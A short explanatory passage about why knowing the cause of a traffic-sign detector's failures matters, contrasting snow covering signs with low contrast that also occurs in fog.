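Not knowing the cause becomes a problem when conditions change. A rule might switch the feature off whenever the ground is white. If the detector misses signs because snow covers them, that rule is stricter than necessary, since many signs will be clear. The rule is too lax if the cause is low contrast, because the detector will also miss signs in fog.
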